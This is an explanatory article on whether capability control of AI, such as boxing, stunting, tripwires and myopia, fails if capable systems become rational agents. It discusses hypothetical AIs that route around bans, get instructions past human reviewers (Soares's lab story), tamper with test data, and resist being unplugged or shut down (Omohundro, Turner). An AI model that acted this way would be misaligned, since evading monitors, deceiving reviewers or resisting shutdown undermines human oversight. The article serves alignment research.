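# Why limits on an AI's abilities might fail if capable systems tend to become rational agents

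## What capability control is, and what convergent rationality claims

Capability control means making an artificial intelligence (AI) system safer by limiting its abilities, knowledge, resources or options. For example, a developer might run the system on a computer without an internet connection or wipe its memory after each task. The main alternative is to shape the system's aims so that it behaves well even when nothing stops it from behaving badly.

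Convergent rationality is a reason to doubt that some of these limits will last. In a 2019 AI Alignment Forum post, *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, the machine-learning researcher David Krueger used the term for the idea that AI systems tend to become more rational as they become more capable, where "rational" means choosing actions for their consequences. Some limits rely on a system staying irrational in a useful way, such as ignoring the future or never considering a certain kind of strategy. If more capable systems do become more rational, those limits weaken as the system grows more powerful, which is when people most need them.

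### Bostrom's two classes of control

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the usual division of the subject in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI systems far more intelligent than people. He treats control as a version of what economists call the principal-agent problem. John Danaher, who summarised the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, illustrates the problem with a buyer who hires an agent to view houses. The buyer cannot tell how many houses the agent visited, and the agent mostly wants the fee. With AI, the developers are like the buyer and the system is like the agent.

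Bostrom offers two classes of remedy. Capability control limits what the system can do, and motivation selection gives it goals that serve human interests. Developers would have to apply either one before the system became superintelligent, because afterwards it might be able to resist any attempt to constrain it. Kaindl and Ferdigg (2019), in *Superintelligence Safety*, reprint his short definitions of the methods in each class. There are four capability control methods:

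- Boxing: the developer leaves the system only a few approved channels through which it can affect the outside world. In the extreme case it sits behind a text terminal and may answer only yes or no.
- Incentives: the developer arranges the system's surroundings so that cooperation pays better than defection, for example by placing it among other AIs of similar power, or by holding rewards that it wants.
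- Stunting: the developer restricts the system's thinking itself, with slow hardware, little memory or a narrow range of data.
- Tripwires: the developer tests the system, possibly without its knowledge, and a mechanism shuts it down if it tries to breach its box, gains an ability too quickly or shows suspicious changes in its internal processing.

A developer using motivation selection might write goals or rules directly into a system, design it to have modest ambitions, give it a procedure for working out which values to follow, or start with a mind that already has good motives and make it more intelligent.

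Current policy writing still makes the same distinction. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) separates the capabilities that would let an AI system undermine human control from the system's "propensity to use" them, and treats both as necessary for a loss of control. Capability control tries to remove the capabilities without having to settle whether the system would tend to use them.

Incentives don't fit neatly into this scheme. Danaher remarks in the IEET summary that they seem to overlap with motivation selection, since a reward works only on a system that wants it. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) instead distinguishes a system's internal properties (its objectives and capabilities) from its external circumstances (its options and incentives). An option here is something the system could do if it tried. Carlsmith gives the example of an employer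 who pays an employee for work, keeps the company bank account out of reach, and relies on law and custom to make theft unattractive. These measures can work even if the employee is dishonest and good at stealing.

### Where a limit sits

Whether a more rational system would escape a limit depends partly on where the limit sits. Some limits, including boxes, restricted options and most tripwires, sit around the system. A computer with no network hardware has no network connection, however clever its software is. Such limits can fail through gaps that the builder did not think of. Danaher recounts Bostrom's example of a sealed computer whose software might generate radio signals by moving electrons around in its own circuits, so that a secure box would need a metal cage to block them. The people who read the system's output are another gap, since the system might persuade them to let it out.

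A developer can also limit what the system remembers or knows, by cutting its memory or confining its training data to a narrow subject such as peptide chemistry. A more technical version restricts the hypothesis class, the set of models of the world that a learning system can represent. If no model in the set connects the system's answers today to the data it will receive next week, the system cannot use that connection in its plans. Bostrom sees a dilemma in all stunting, because a heavily stunted system is just ordinary software and a lightly stunted one may overcome its handicap. He also doubts that people can tell which data are narrow, since facts about one field often contain hints about others.

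A limit can also lie in the system's time horizon. Researchers call a system myopic if its training or design makes it care only about the immediate result. In reinforcement learning, where behaviour that earns a higher score becomes more likely, the designer sets the horizon with a number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The system maximises

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward $t$ steps from now. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward fifty steps away counts for about half a percent of its face value. With $\gamma = 0$ only the present reward counts, and the system is fully myopic.

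Bostrom's most detailed incentive scheme uses a steep discount of this kind. The system wants secret strings of numbers, which its developers hand over one at a time. The first string is worth 99 percent of all the value the system could ever obtain, the second is worth 99 percent of what is left, and so on. Everything after the next string is therefore worth only 1 percent of the remaining total, so the system would gain little from a long-range plot. Bostrom calculates that the system would always cooperate if it believed that defecting carried at least a 2 percent risk of losing the next string and cooperating carried less than a 1 percent risk. He still doubts the scheme, because the system might take precautions if it came to distrust the people who hold the strings or feared that they would make mistakes.

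Finally, a limit can govern how hard the system optimises. *Superintelligence 12*, a post from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, gives the standard argument that a small goal is not enough: an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips, and which seems to have made them, still gains more by checking the count again than by stopping. A limit on effort therefore has to include a rule for when to stop. One reader of *Superintelligence 13*, the group's post on capability control, proposed that a system should halt and wait for instructions once it is 99.95 percent sure that it has improved its objective by at least 1 percent.

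Limits on time horizon and effort are close to motivation selection, since a system that does not care about next year has, in a sense, a different aim from one that does. They count as capability control here because the developer leaves the task unchanged and restricts how far the system will go in pursuing it. Unlike a sealed room, they hold only while the system continues to make decisions in the limited way its designer intended, and this difference matters for Krueger's thesis.

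### The thesis and the test-data example

Krueger introduces the thesis with a classifier, a program that learns to put labels on things. Suppose the program sorts photographs of birds into crows and ravens. In some of the photographs the two look the same, so even the best possible program will make mistakes. Statisticians call this floor the Bayes error rate:

$$\text{Bayes error} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_x\big[\max_y P(y \mid x)\big]$$

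Here $x$ is a photograph, $y$ is a label, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over all the photographs in the test. If 90 percent of the birds in a certain kind of blurred photograph are ravens, the best answer is "raven", which is wrong one time in ten, and better prediction cannot reduce that error.

Changing the test can lower the error floor. If someone replaces the test photographs with only pictures of ravens, $P(\text{raven} \mid x)$ equals 1 for every picture, the floor drops to zero, and a program that always answers "raven" scores 100 percent. An agent that wanted a high score and had access to the test files would prefer to swap the photographs.

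Ordinary classifiers do not seem to do this, even when they have the opportunity. Krueger offers this as personal experience and cites no experiment, but it is consistent with how training works. The training procedure compares each prediction with the correct label and adjusts the program's internal numbers to reduce the error on those examples. It never calculates what the score would be if the examples were different.

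An argument in Cohen and Hutter's *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* suggests that this could remain true of far more advanced predictors. Cohen and Hutter imagine a predictor with a component that pursues accuracy as a goal. To choose well, the component needs a model of what its choices do. That model could cover only the computation that ends in the prediction, or it could also cover the physical computer, the planet around it, and how a choice inside the program might affect them. Both models fit everything that happened in training, because no choice ever had a visible effect outside the computation. The smaller model is much simpler, so a learner that favours simple explanations should settle on it, and the component would then have no reason to interfere with anything outside the computation. Cohen and Hutter make this argument about systems that learn to imitate people,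 but it also applies to the bird classifier as long as its answers never change the data it later learns from.

Much depends on that condition. In a short follow-up later the same month, *False assumptions and leaky abstractions in machine learning and AI safety*, Krueger pointed out that most machine-learning research enforces it trivially, by drawing training and test examples at random from one fixed collection. Good behaviour in that setting is weak evidence of how a system will behave when its outputs do affect its future data. Krueger recommends experiments that give learners a real chance to violate the condition.

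If the strong version of the convergent rationality thesis were true, the classifier's good behaviour would not last. With enough capacity and enough pressure from training towards higher scores, it would become more rational and begin to tamper with the test. Likewise, any system that follows fixed rules or ignores some of its options would, with enough capability, turn into one that picks whatever action has the best results. Developers could then not hope to build agents that never acquire instrumental goals, such as gathering resources or staying switched on, which help with almost any other aim. Krueger suspects that the strong version is wrong, and adds that several versions of the thesis probably need separating. When Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, drafted a summary in which AI systems "must" become more rational, Krueger replied that "must" was too strong. His own wording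 was that unbounded increases in capability drive an unbounded increase in rationality.

Convergent rationality is easy to confuse with two other claims. The first is the instrumental convergence thesis, which says that nearly all systems that already pursue goals will have reason to seek power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that no leading defence establishes this thesis in a form strong enough to support the usual argument for existential risk. That criticism leaves open whether a system without goals would acquire them. The second claim is that people will deliberately build goal-directed agents because they are useful. Krueger considers this separate from convergent rationality and a larger source of risk.

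Rationality also involves more than pursuing a goal well. Krueger's example is a reinforcement learner with a restricted hypothesis class. It may be highly competent, even superhuman, at its task and still be unable to consider large parts of reality. According to the thesis, given enough computation and contact with the world, such a learner would tend to widen the range of models it can effectively use, perhaps by drawing on resources around it and eventually by modifying itself.

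### Irrationality as a form of control

Because the bird classifier is blind to the test files, its developer doesn't need to lock them away. Krueger generalises from this: "Irrationality can be viewed as a form of capability control." If irrationality is a dependable form of control, developers could build very intelligent systems and keep them safe by making them myopic or by restricting what they can represent. Much of the remaining difficulty would be the political one of getting everyone to build them that way.

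Krueger acknowledges that the label "capability control" has confused people, since a lack of agency does not look much like a restriction. However, a commenter on *Superintelligence 13* had already suggested a similar use of the term. The commenter observed that Bostrom's book seems to assume that intelligent things are agents, and that given this assumption, a design with strong cognitive abilities and no agency might count as capability control.

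The most developed current design of this kind is Scientist AI, from a group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An earlier paper on it, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), describes a system explicitly trained to be non-agentic and addresses the worry that agency might emerge anyway. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal version, a predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true. Its training depends only on a fixed dataset and a set of prior beliefs, and the effects of releasing a prediction never return to it as a reward. This deliberately preserves the condition that keeps the bird classifier harmless. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to yield a dangerous predictor. One intuition behind the proof is that dangerous predictors are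 very rare among possible predictors. Another, which the strong thesis directly challenges, is that nothing in training pushes systematically towards them.

If irrationality fails as a limit, Krueger expects the failure to come as a surprise. Shah's draft summary described an AI working out how to evade its controls, and Krueger replied that this gets the order backwards. In the case he has in mind, a system that did not think of itself as an agent starts to do so. That change is itself the failure, so there may be no earlier escape attempt for a tripwire to detect.

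Testing gives less protection here than it seems to. Suppose a developer runs a thousand independent tests on a myopic system and it never acts for the sake of a later result. By a standard rule of thumb, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the system's true failure rate under those conditions is below about 0.3 percent. But that figure applies only to the system tested. If rationality appears only above some threshold of capability, every system below the threshold will pass, and the developer can't tell from the results how near the threshold is. Carlsmith makes the related point in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that developers can rely on observed good behaviour to the extent that later circumstances resemble those in which they observed it. A more capable successor is a large change in circumstances. For this reason, Krueger thinks that careful people acting in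 good faith could still fail if they wrongly dismissed the thesis.

### Three causes of a leak

A leak is any case where a system achieves what a limit should have prevented. Leaks have different causes, and most of them are weak evidence for convergent rationality. Each cause can be illustrated with a family that keeps its biscuits in a latched cupboard.

One possibility is that someone fitted the latch badly, so it never catches. Anyone who pulls the door gets a biscuit, even a toddler who doesn't know the door should be shut. The equivalent in AI is a badly built limit, such as a network rule with a typo. We can learn about the builder's work from this kind of failure, but very little about the system.

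Training can produce behavior that gets around a limit even if the system doesn't understand the limit. A dog that paws at a door at random may eventually lift the latch and get a biscuit. The reward strengthens that movement over others, so within a month the dog opens the door in seconds without understanding how latches work. Something similar seems to have happened with a simulated robot that had no memory and apparently used the position of its arms to store information.

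The family may also have a teenager, who remembers that the neighbours have a spare key to the house, waits until everyone is out and invents an excuse to borrow it. The teenager chose this plan for its result, and will come up with another if the neighbours are away.

The dog and the teenager both get the biscuits, so an observer can't tell from the empty tin which one had been there. The difference appears when the family replaces the latch with a bolt. The dog has to start again with random pawing, while the teenager thinks about how to open the bolt. Researchers can test an AI system the same way, by changing the obstacle and checking whether the system adapts its workaround without further training.

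The teenager's leak supports the thesis because the teenager reasoned a way around the limit, while the dog's supports it only partly. If reward taught the dog a single trick, the leak shows only that training reinforces whatever raises the score, which machine-learning researchers already knew. But if the dog met hundreds of different latches and began to inspect any closed door for a way in, training would have produced a general habit of choosing actions for their results in an animal that began without one, which is the development Krueger describes. A leak can also have more than one cause, since a system that reasons well will often get out through a gap its builders left. Such a leak supports the thesis only if a system without that reasoning would have missed the gap.

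## The view that capable systems will work around their limits

Some researchers expect capable AI systems to work around the limits placed on them. They think a system that is good at finding plans will also find the ones its developers forgot to rule out. Some add that a system that starts out irrational has a reason to correct itself, because irrationality keeps it from achieving some of its goals.

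### Omohundro's argument that an AI will want to be rational

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the best-known case for self-correction in his 2008 paper "The Basic AI Drives". In the accompanying conference talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he argued that powerful systems will converge on one architecture, however differently they start out. He uses "drive" to mean a tendency that any sufficiently advanced system will have unless someone deliberately counteracts it.

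The argument starts with a system that has goals and can examine its own workings, so it can further its goals by finding and fixing its own faults. Suppose it schedules deliveries and weighs drivers' time against fuel. In the morning its rules value an hour of driving at £10, so it spends an extra hour to save £12 of fuel. In the afternoon it follows different rules that value an hour at £30, so it spends £25 of fuel to save an hour. The two hours cancel out, and the system has wasted £13. If it had valued an hour at the same price all day, anywhere between £12 and £25, it would have turned down both trades.

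Omohundro expects the system to repair faults like this by working out its goals and expressing them as a utility function, a rule that scores how good each outcome is. It would then choose the action with the highest expected utility, the average of those scores weighted by how likely each outcome is. It would also protect the utility function from change, since a later version with different goals would do less to achieve the current ones.

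If this is right, a developer can't rely on a capable system staying inconsistent for long. But *AI prediction case study 5*, a review of Omohundro's claims, points out that even if inconsistent agents lose resources, it doesn't follow that an AI will be driven to become a maximiser. It also notes that Omohundro accepts that real agents can only approximate rationality. If the scheduler would need £20 a day of extra computing to avoid losing £13 a day, it does better to leave the fault alone.

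A bigger limitation is that Omohundro's argument starts with a system that already has goals and inspects itself. The bird classifier has no goals and doesn't inspect itself, so it has no losses to notice and no reason to repair anything. The argument explains how a partly rational agent might become more rational, but not how something that isn't an agent would become one.

Omohundro's other main argument, in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), is that a rational system will seek resources as an instrumental goal, whatever its other goals are. Most goals require physical and computational resources, and more resources usually allow better outcomes. His example is a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. It can't win if it is unplugged, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental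 Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares develop the worry that an agent with a harmless goal could do serious harm through the side effects of pursuing it.

Developers often limit a system's capabilities by withholding the things on Omohundro's list. A goal-directed system without network access or computing power therefore has a reason to get them.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

A limit can also fail even if the system's aims and habits of choice stay the same. When developers forbid a bad plan but leave in place the goal that made it attractive, the system tends to find a similar plan that is still allowed. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the "nearest unblocked strategy". *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the explanatory site Arbital, describes a system whose goal is human happiness. At first it organises files and tells jokes. As it becomes more capable, it considers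 giving people heroin, and when its programmers penalise that, it turns to cocaine.

Suppose the system values the heroin plan at 100, the cocaine plan at 98, and the jokes and filing, which the developers intended, at 60. The developers subtract 100 from any plan that involves heroin, which brings that plan down to 0. The system then picks cocaine, which it values only 2 percent less than heroin, so nothing has improved for the developers. When they penalize cocaine too, the system picks the jokes and filing, and they may think they have solved the problem. Then the system becomes capable enough to invent a new drug, which it values at 99 and which the developers haven't penalized.

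To make the bans work, the developers would have to ban every plan that the system values above 60. If there are 200 such plans and the bans catch 99 percent of them, two remain. Because the system searches for the best plan still allowed, it finds these gaps in the bans and picks the better of the two plans.

Arbital gives three conditions for expecting this pattern. First, something searches for plans by a fixed criterion, which a plan similar to the banned one can also meet. Second, the setting offers too many options for the developers to check every similar plan. In noughts and crosses, they could forbid the centre square and confirm by inspection that no other square does nearly the same job, but they can't do that with all the chemicals that affect the brain. Third, the developers lack an exact definition of what they value. If they had one, they could give it to the system and wouldn't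 need the bans.

The search for a workaround can happen during training as well as inside the system. Reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that scores well, so if developers penalise one bad behaviour, training may settle on a similar one that the penalty misses.

One reader commenting on the entry doubts that sensible developers would build a system to maximise a stated goal minus a list of penalties, because the design looks hopeless from the start. The reply is that other designs will probably also end up maximising something over a rich set of options. Both sides agree that the pattern follows from that kind of maximising, but they disagree about whether advanced systems will do it.

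Arbital recommends listing what the system may do instead of what it may not do. A system that can use only approved kinds of plans has far fewer ways around a ban, although it also can't use good plans that nobody thought to approve.

### Deep deceptiveness

A developer might try to avoid the problem by training a system never to think about a forbidden kind of plan. Nate Soares argues in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023) that general problem-solving skill can defeat this training too.

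Soares imagines an AI that designs biology experiments and sends instructions to a laboratory run by people. Its developers have trained it not to deceive, and an internal mechanism cuts off any line of thought that leads toward deception. The operators review long instructions before acting on them and often reject them. The AI doesn't remember the rejections, because its developers left interrupted episodes out of its training. It remembers only that the laboratory took longer to start on longer instructions.

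The AI now has an unusually long set of instructions to send.

1. A routine check for problems extrapolates from the past delays. It finds a more than 1 percent chance that the new instructions will lock up the laboratory for 200 years. Training has taught the AI to avoid large accidents, so it treats the delay as an obstacle.
2. The AI looks for patterns. Delays increase with length and with some kinds of novelty, and they also depend on the sort of questions the operators ask that day. The natural next step is to think about the operators' review, and the mechanism cuts that thought off.
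3. A monitoring process notices that the work has stalled and restarts it, but it stalls again.
4. The monitoring process tries a general technique that has worked elsewhere. It translates the problem into an abstract graph and has another process search for a route to the goal. Some points on the graph stand for operators, and some of the numbers show how carefully each operator checks.
5. The search finds a route: wait for a particular weekday, and send a dozen or so small requests first. The AI now has a plan for getting its instructions past the reviewers.

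The mechanism never activates, because it has only ever worked on direct thoughts about people, not graphs. Extending it to graphs could damage the AI's ability to play strategy games or route network traffic, which rely on the same technique.

Each step in the story is useful and innocent by itself, and no part of the AI aims to deceive anyone. Soares explains that the AI's situation makes deceiving the operators advantageous. Banning one way of thinking doesn't change that, and a good general problem-solver has many ways to discover the advantage. This AI is more like the teenager in the cupboard example than the dog. If the developers blocked the graph method, it would try another technique without further training.

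The story also shows how one limit can undermine another. The AI didn't remember the rejections, so it didn't know that a delay usually meant a person was reading its instructions, and it mistook a safety check for a serious accident.

Soares sees two possible solutions. Developers could make deception useless to the AI, so that however hard it considered the question, it would correctly decide against deceiving them. Or they could ensure it never combines its techniques in this way. He thinks the second is possible, but only for people who understand the AI's internal workings far better than he expects developers to. In an extreme case, the AI might write a second AI that lacked the mechanism.

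Soares calls the story fanciful, and no experiment supports it. Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, who read a draft, asked why the AI would take such an elaborate route when a more mundane one might work. Xu also thought that most people working on honesty would train an AI to report its reasoning faithfully, not just penalise deception. Soares answered that as the AI became more capable, shallow training in honest reporting could fail in much the same way. His argument requires an AI that pursues many small objectives with flexible techniques, a much weaker assumption than Omohundro's ideal maximiser.

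### The money pump

Omohundro's claim that irrational agents lose out is one of several coherence arguments. An agent is coherent if its preferences are consistent enough for us to describe it as maximising a single measure of value. To show how incoherence harms an agent, people usually describe a money pump, a series of trades that leaves the agent with less than it started with.

A hypothetical trading program prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple. It will pay $1 to swap a fruit for one it prefers. It starts with an apple and $10.

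| Trade | Gives up | Receives | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | apple and $1 | cherry | $9 |
| 2 | cherry and $1 | banana | $8 |
| 3 | banana and $1 | apple | $7 |

Every trade matched the program's preferences, but the program now has the same apple and $3 less. After nine trades, it has the apple and $1. No utility function fits these preferences, because the apple would need a higher number than the banana, the banana a higher number than the cherry, and the cherry a higher number than the apple.

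According to coherence arguments, sufficiently advanced systems will not accept losses like this and will therefore end up maximising expected utility. But a system that foresees all three trades can avoid this particular pump by refusing the first one, without changing its preferences. The pump also can't harm a system that is never offered such trades. The bird classifier never trades anything, so it would lose nothing even if its outputs implied circular preferences.

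### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem establishes

Writers on AI safety often back up the money pump with a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is any set of outcomes with a probability attached to each. Four conditions matter:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
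- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it still prefers X when we mix both with the same chance of some third lottery.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture is worse.

An agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function $u$ such that the agent likes lottery $L$ at least as much as lottery $M$ exactly when

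$$\sum_i p_i\,u(x_i) \;\geq\; \sum_i q_i\,u(x_i)$$

Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities of outcome $x_i$ under $L$ and $M$. To find the utilities, we can set the best outcome at 1 and the worst at 0. If the agent is indifferent between a banana and a gamble with a 70 percent chance of the best outcome and a 30 percent chance of the worst, the banana's utility is 0.7.

The theorem is correct, but people often claim that it proves more than it does. *AI prediction case study 5*, for instance, presents it as a proof that others can exploit any agent that does not maximise expected utility. As the philosopher Elliott Thornley points out in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the theorem does not concern exploitation. It also gives no reason to think that an agent will meet the four conditions, or will come closer to meeting them as it becomes more capable. It only shows when we can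 describe an agent's preferences in terms of expected utility, whether or not the agent calculates utilities.

### Two replies to the coherence argument

Rohin Shah replies that any behaviour can be described as maximising expected utility. We can write down a utility function for a robot that only twitches, giving 1 to every history of the world in which the robot behaves exactly as it does and 0 to every other history. The robot then maximises expected utility, and no money pump can exploit it. Yet it has no use for money or computing power, because it already gets the highest possible score. We therefore can't infer from coherence alone whether a system will try to escape a limit.

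Defenders of coherence arguments answer that utility functions over whole histories are a trick. If we agree in advance that the trading program cares only about fruit and money, its circular trades really are a mistake. This answer is fair, but somebody first has to show that an AI system cares about things like money, and that doesn't follow from the theorem. Two post titles on the Alignment Forum's *Coherence Arguments* page suggest that the two sides have moved closer together. Shah's is "Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior", and Katja Grace's later one is "Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior". A force is weaker than an entailment because other pressures can outweigh it.

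Thornley disputes the premise that incoherent agents must lose out, focusing on completeness. An agent can lack a preference between two things without being indifferent between them. If you are indifferent between two pots of $10, you will prefer whichever one gets an extra dollar. But if you have to choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, you may be unable to rank them, and may still be unable to if a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. An agent with even one such gap violates completeness, so we can't describe it as maximising expected utility.

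Gaps in your preferences seem to expose you to a money pump. You start with the egg and a dollar, and swap them for the album, which you don't consider worse. You then swap the album for the egg alone, which you don't consider worse than the album. These trades leave you a dollar poorer for no gain.

However, your preferences didn't require you to make both trades. Thornley proposes avoiding the pump by never choosing something you like less than an option you have already turned down. Under this policy, you refuse the plain egg and keep the album because you already turned down the egg with the dollar. This doesn't go against your preferences, since you never preferred the plain egg to the album. Thornley proves that the policy never conflicts with an agent's preferences, provided its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can work out what it would do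 later.

The most careful money pumps for the three conditions other than completeness, by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, all depend on the agent's preferences being complete. Critics say Thornley defines "coherence theorem" too narrowly, and that looser results linking self-defeating choices to some kind of inconsistency should also count. Even if they are right, a very capable agent could have incomplete preferences without losing anything as a result, so competition alone need not turn it into an expected utility maximiser.

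An agent with gaps in its preferences could still work around a limit. It may have no preference between eggs and albums but clearly prefer a plan worth 98 to one worth 60.

### Do most goals favour power?

Other researchers have tried to prove that power is useful for most goals. The best-known result is a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which Thorstad sets out in detail. The theorem concerns an agent that moves through a finite set of states, each with a reward. If the possible futures from one choice include a relabelled copy of all those from another, then the choice with more futures is at least as likely to be optimal under most ways of assigning the rewards.

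Suppose an agent can switch itself off for good, or stay on and settle permanently in one of three rooms. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these four end states. Being switched off gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so in the other 18 an agent that cares enough about the future will stay on. Turner and colleagues conclude that optimal agents tend to avoid being shut down. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that such agents will tend to gather resources at other agents' expense.

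Thorstad tests this counting argument by supposing that developers replace the single "off" state with nine harmless states in which the agent counts sheep. The agent can move among these states but never leave them. One of them now has the highest reward in three-quarters of the assignments, so by the same reasoning most agents would choose to count sheep. If so, developers have an easy fix. But if the reasoning fails here because a sensible agent would see that the nine states are much alike, then counting states is a poor guide to what agents do.

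Thorstad's deeper objection is that training does not assign goals at random. Many possible sets of values favour robbing an old lady, but someone who would never do it hasn't avoided those values merely by luck. Similarly, we can infer little from the share of possible reward functions that favour staying on, because training shapes what a system values. Thorstad adds that language models already understand instructions too well to make crude mistakes. When he told OpenAI's GPT-4o that its only aim was to cure cancer quickly, it refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. The objection about training is strong, but the GPT-4o example is weak evidence because a model's answer in a conversation may not match what it does during a long task.

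The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), grants the random goals and still finds much less convergence than Omohundro or Bostrom expected. Gallow separates two claims that their arguments tend to run together. Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, but few people try to become billionaires, because the attempt costs too much and will probably fail. That something is useful to have doesn't make it worth pursuing. (Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that such arguments also owe us an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.)

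Gallow then imagines a perfectly rational agent with randomly chosen desires. In a single choice between two actions, it is equally likely to prefer either one. With more options or a series of choices, it is biased towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards actions that give it more choices later. Suppose ten prizes appear, one per day, and the game ends when the agent takes one. The first prize is its favourite only one time in ten, so it waits nine times in ten.

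This bias can work against survival. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it lives. Roulette offers more possible later choices, so the bias favours playing it. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement. Even the bias towards keeping one's desires is open to dispute, since Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

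Critics of Gallow reply that his models contain nothing that works like a resource, so unsurprisingly he finds no bias towards resources. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) comes closer to modelling what Omohundro had in mind. He measures an agent's power by the range of lotteries over final outcomes that it can bring about. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first extends the second in every direction, as a large supply of money or energy might, the agent will almost certainly choose the first.

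Much of the difference between Gallow and Tarsney comes from what they let an agent care about. Gallow's agent may have desires about every detail of what happens, including its own actions, so it might dislike pausing its work to gather resources. Tarsney's agent cares only about final outcomes, not how it reaches them. The more a system can care about its own conduct, the less we can predict from its rationality alone, which is close to Shah's point about the twitching robot.

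Tarsney also proves that power can't rank every pair of options. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. A second lets it raise any one of them to a probability of one half, with one sixth for each of the rest. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the other three equally does better in the first position, because it can rule out the outcome it hates, which would still have a one in six chance in the second. An agent that wants one outcome and cares nothing for the rest does better in the second position, where its chance of getting that outcome is one half instead of one third. Without knowing something about the agent's goals, we can't say which position it will choose.

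The prediction is firmer when an agent could get nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would help an agent achieve almost any goal. An agent with many rivals has much less to gain from seeking power and may lose a lot by trying.

### What survives the objections

None of these results shows that systems become rational as they become more capable. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem describes agents that already meet its conditions, and Turner and colleagues' theorem describes policies that are already optimal. The money pump gives a system a reason to change only if the system already has preferences and is offered trades that exploit them.

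However, much of the criticism targets a stronger claim than the one that matters for capability control. Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that a wide range of agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. A system can get around a limit while seeking far less power than that. If it finds a forbidden network connection useful for one task, it has a reason to use it, even if it has no interest in further power and would willingly let people switch it off afterwards.

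The arguments based on the nearest unblocked strategy and Soares's story hold up best, because they require neither complete preferences nor a general drive to acquire resources. If a system searches widely for plans that score well, and its limit is a list of forbidden plans in a setting too complex to check, we should expect it to find a plan that the list omits. The risk grows with the power of the search and the value of what the limit blocks. It shrinks when developers give the system only a few options and can inspect each one, as with Bostrom's sealed machine that may answer only yes or no.

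This claim is about systems that already search for plans and select them by their results, or are trained by a process that does. Whether a system without such a search will acquire one depends on what training produces and what developers choose to build.

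## The view that rationality is a design choice

Krueger regards the main argument against convergent rationality as being that developers could choose to build systems that are intelligent without being rational in his sense. To a machine-learning engineer, he writes, rationality looks like "more or less a design choice". The engineer can make an agent myopic, give it a flawed model of its surroundings, or give it a fixed reasoning procedure. More data and computing power would then make the system more intelligent, but not necessarily more rational.

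A partly rational system might still try to redesign itself. Krueger suspects that this has limits. Just as someone who keeps adding one never reaches infinity, an agent that keeps improving its reasoning may never arrive at a different kind of reasoning. He acknowledges that random changes and evolutionary pressure could produce a kind of reasoning that an AI wouldn't reach by improving itself.

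One commenter on Krueger's post pictured a landscape where each point is a possible set of goals and habits of choice. If the thesis is right, the landscape is a basin with consequentialism at the bottom, and systems tend to slide towards it. The commenter thinks the landscape is a flat plain with some dangerous patches. On this view, a system that starts in a safe place stays there unless something moves it, and nothing systematically moves it towards consequentialism.

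Another commenter thought that anyone who relies on the view that rationality is a design choice needs either strong arguments for it or "technology for making CRT not true", where CRT is the convergent rationality thesis. Several researchers have proposed designs that could serve as that technology.

### Services with a task, a budget and an end

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, the engineer Eric Drexler proposes a large collection of AI services instead of one general agent. LessWrong's entry *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time.

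Drexler's favourite example is translation, in which a system takes in one string of text and produces another. Doing this well may require knowledge of history and chemistry, and extensive knowledge of human motives, but the system's task is only to produce the text. Extra intelligence improves the translation without giving the system goals about what happens afterwards.

Drexler uses Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to limit the claim that intelligent systems will seek resources and survival. The thesis says that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal. If so, a very intelligent system can have a goal that ends this afternoon, and it would gain nothing from a power station that takes a year to build. Giving a system a narrow subject isn't enough to stop it seeking resources, since even a chess player like Omohundro's robot has a use for more of them. But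 if the robot has to move within ten seconds, it has no time to gather any.

He also expects optimisation to make systems narrower. A race car can't carry a busload of passengers, because its designers removed everything that didn't help it go fast. Similarly, if developers count computing as a cost, training should remove abilities that a service doesn't need.

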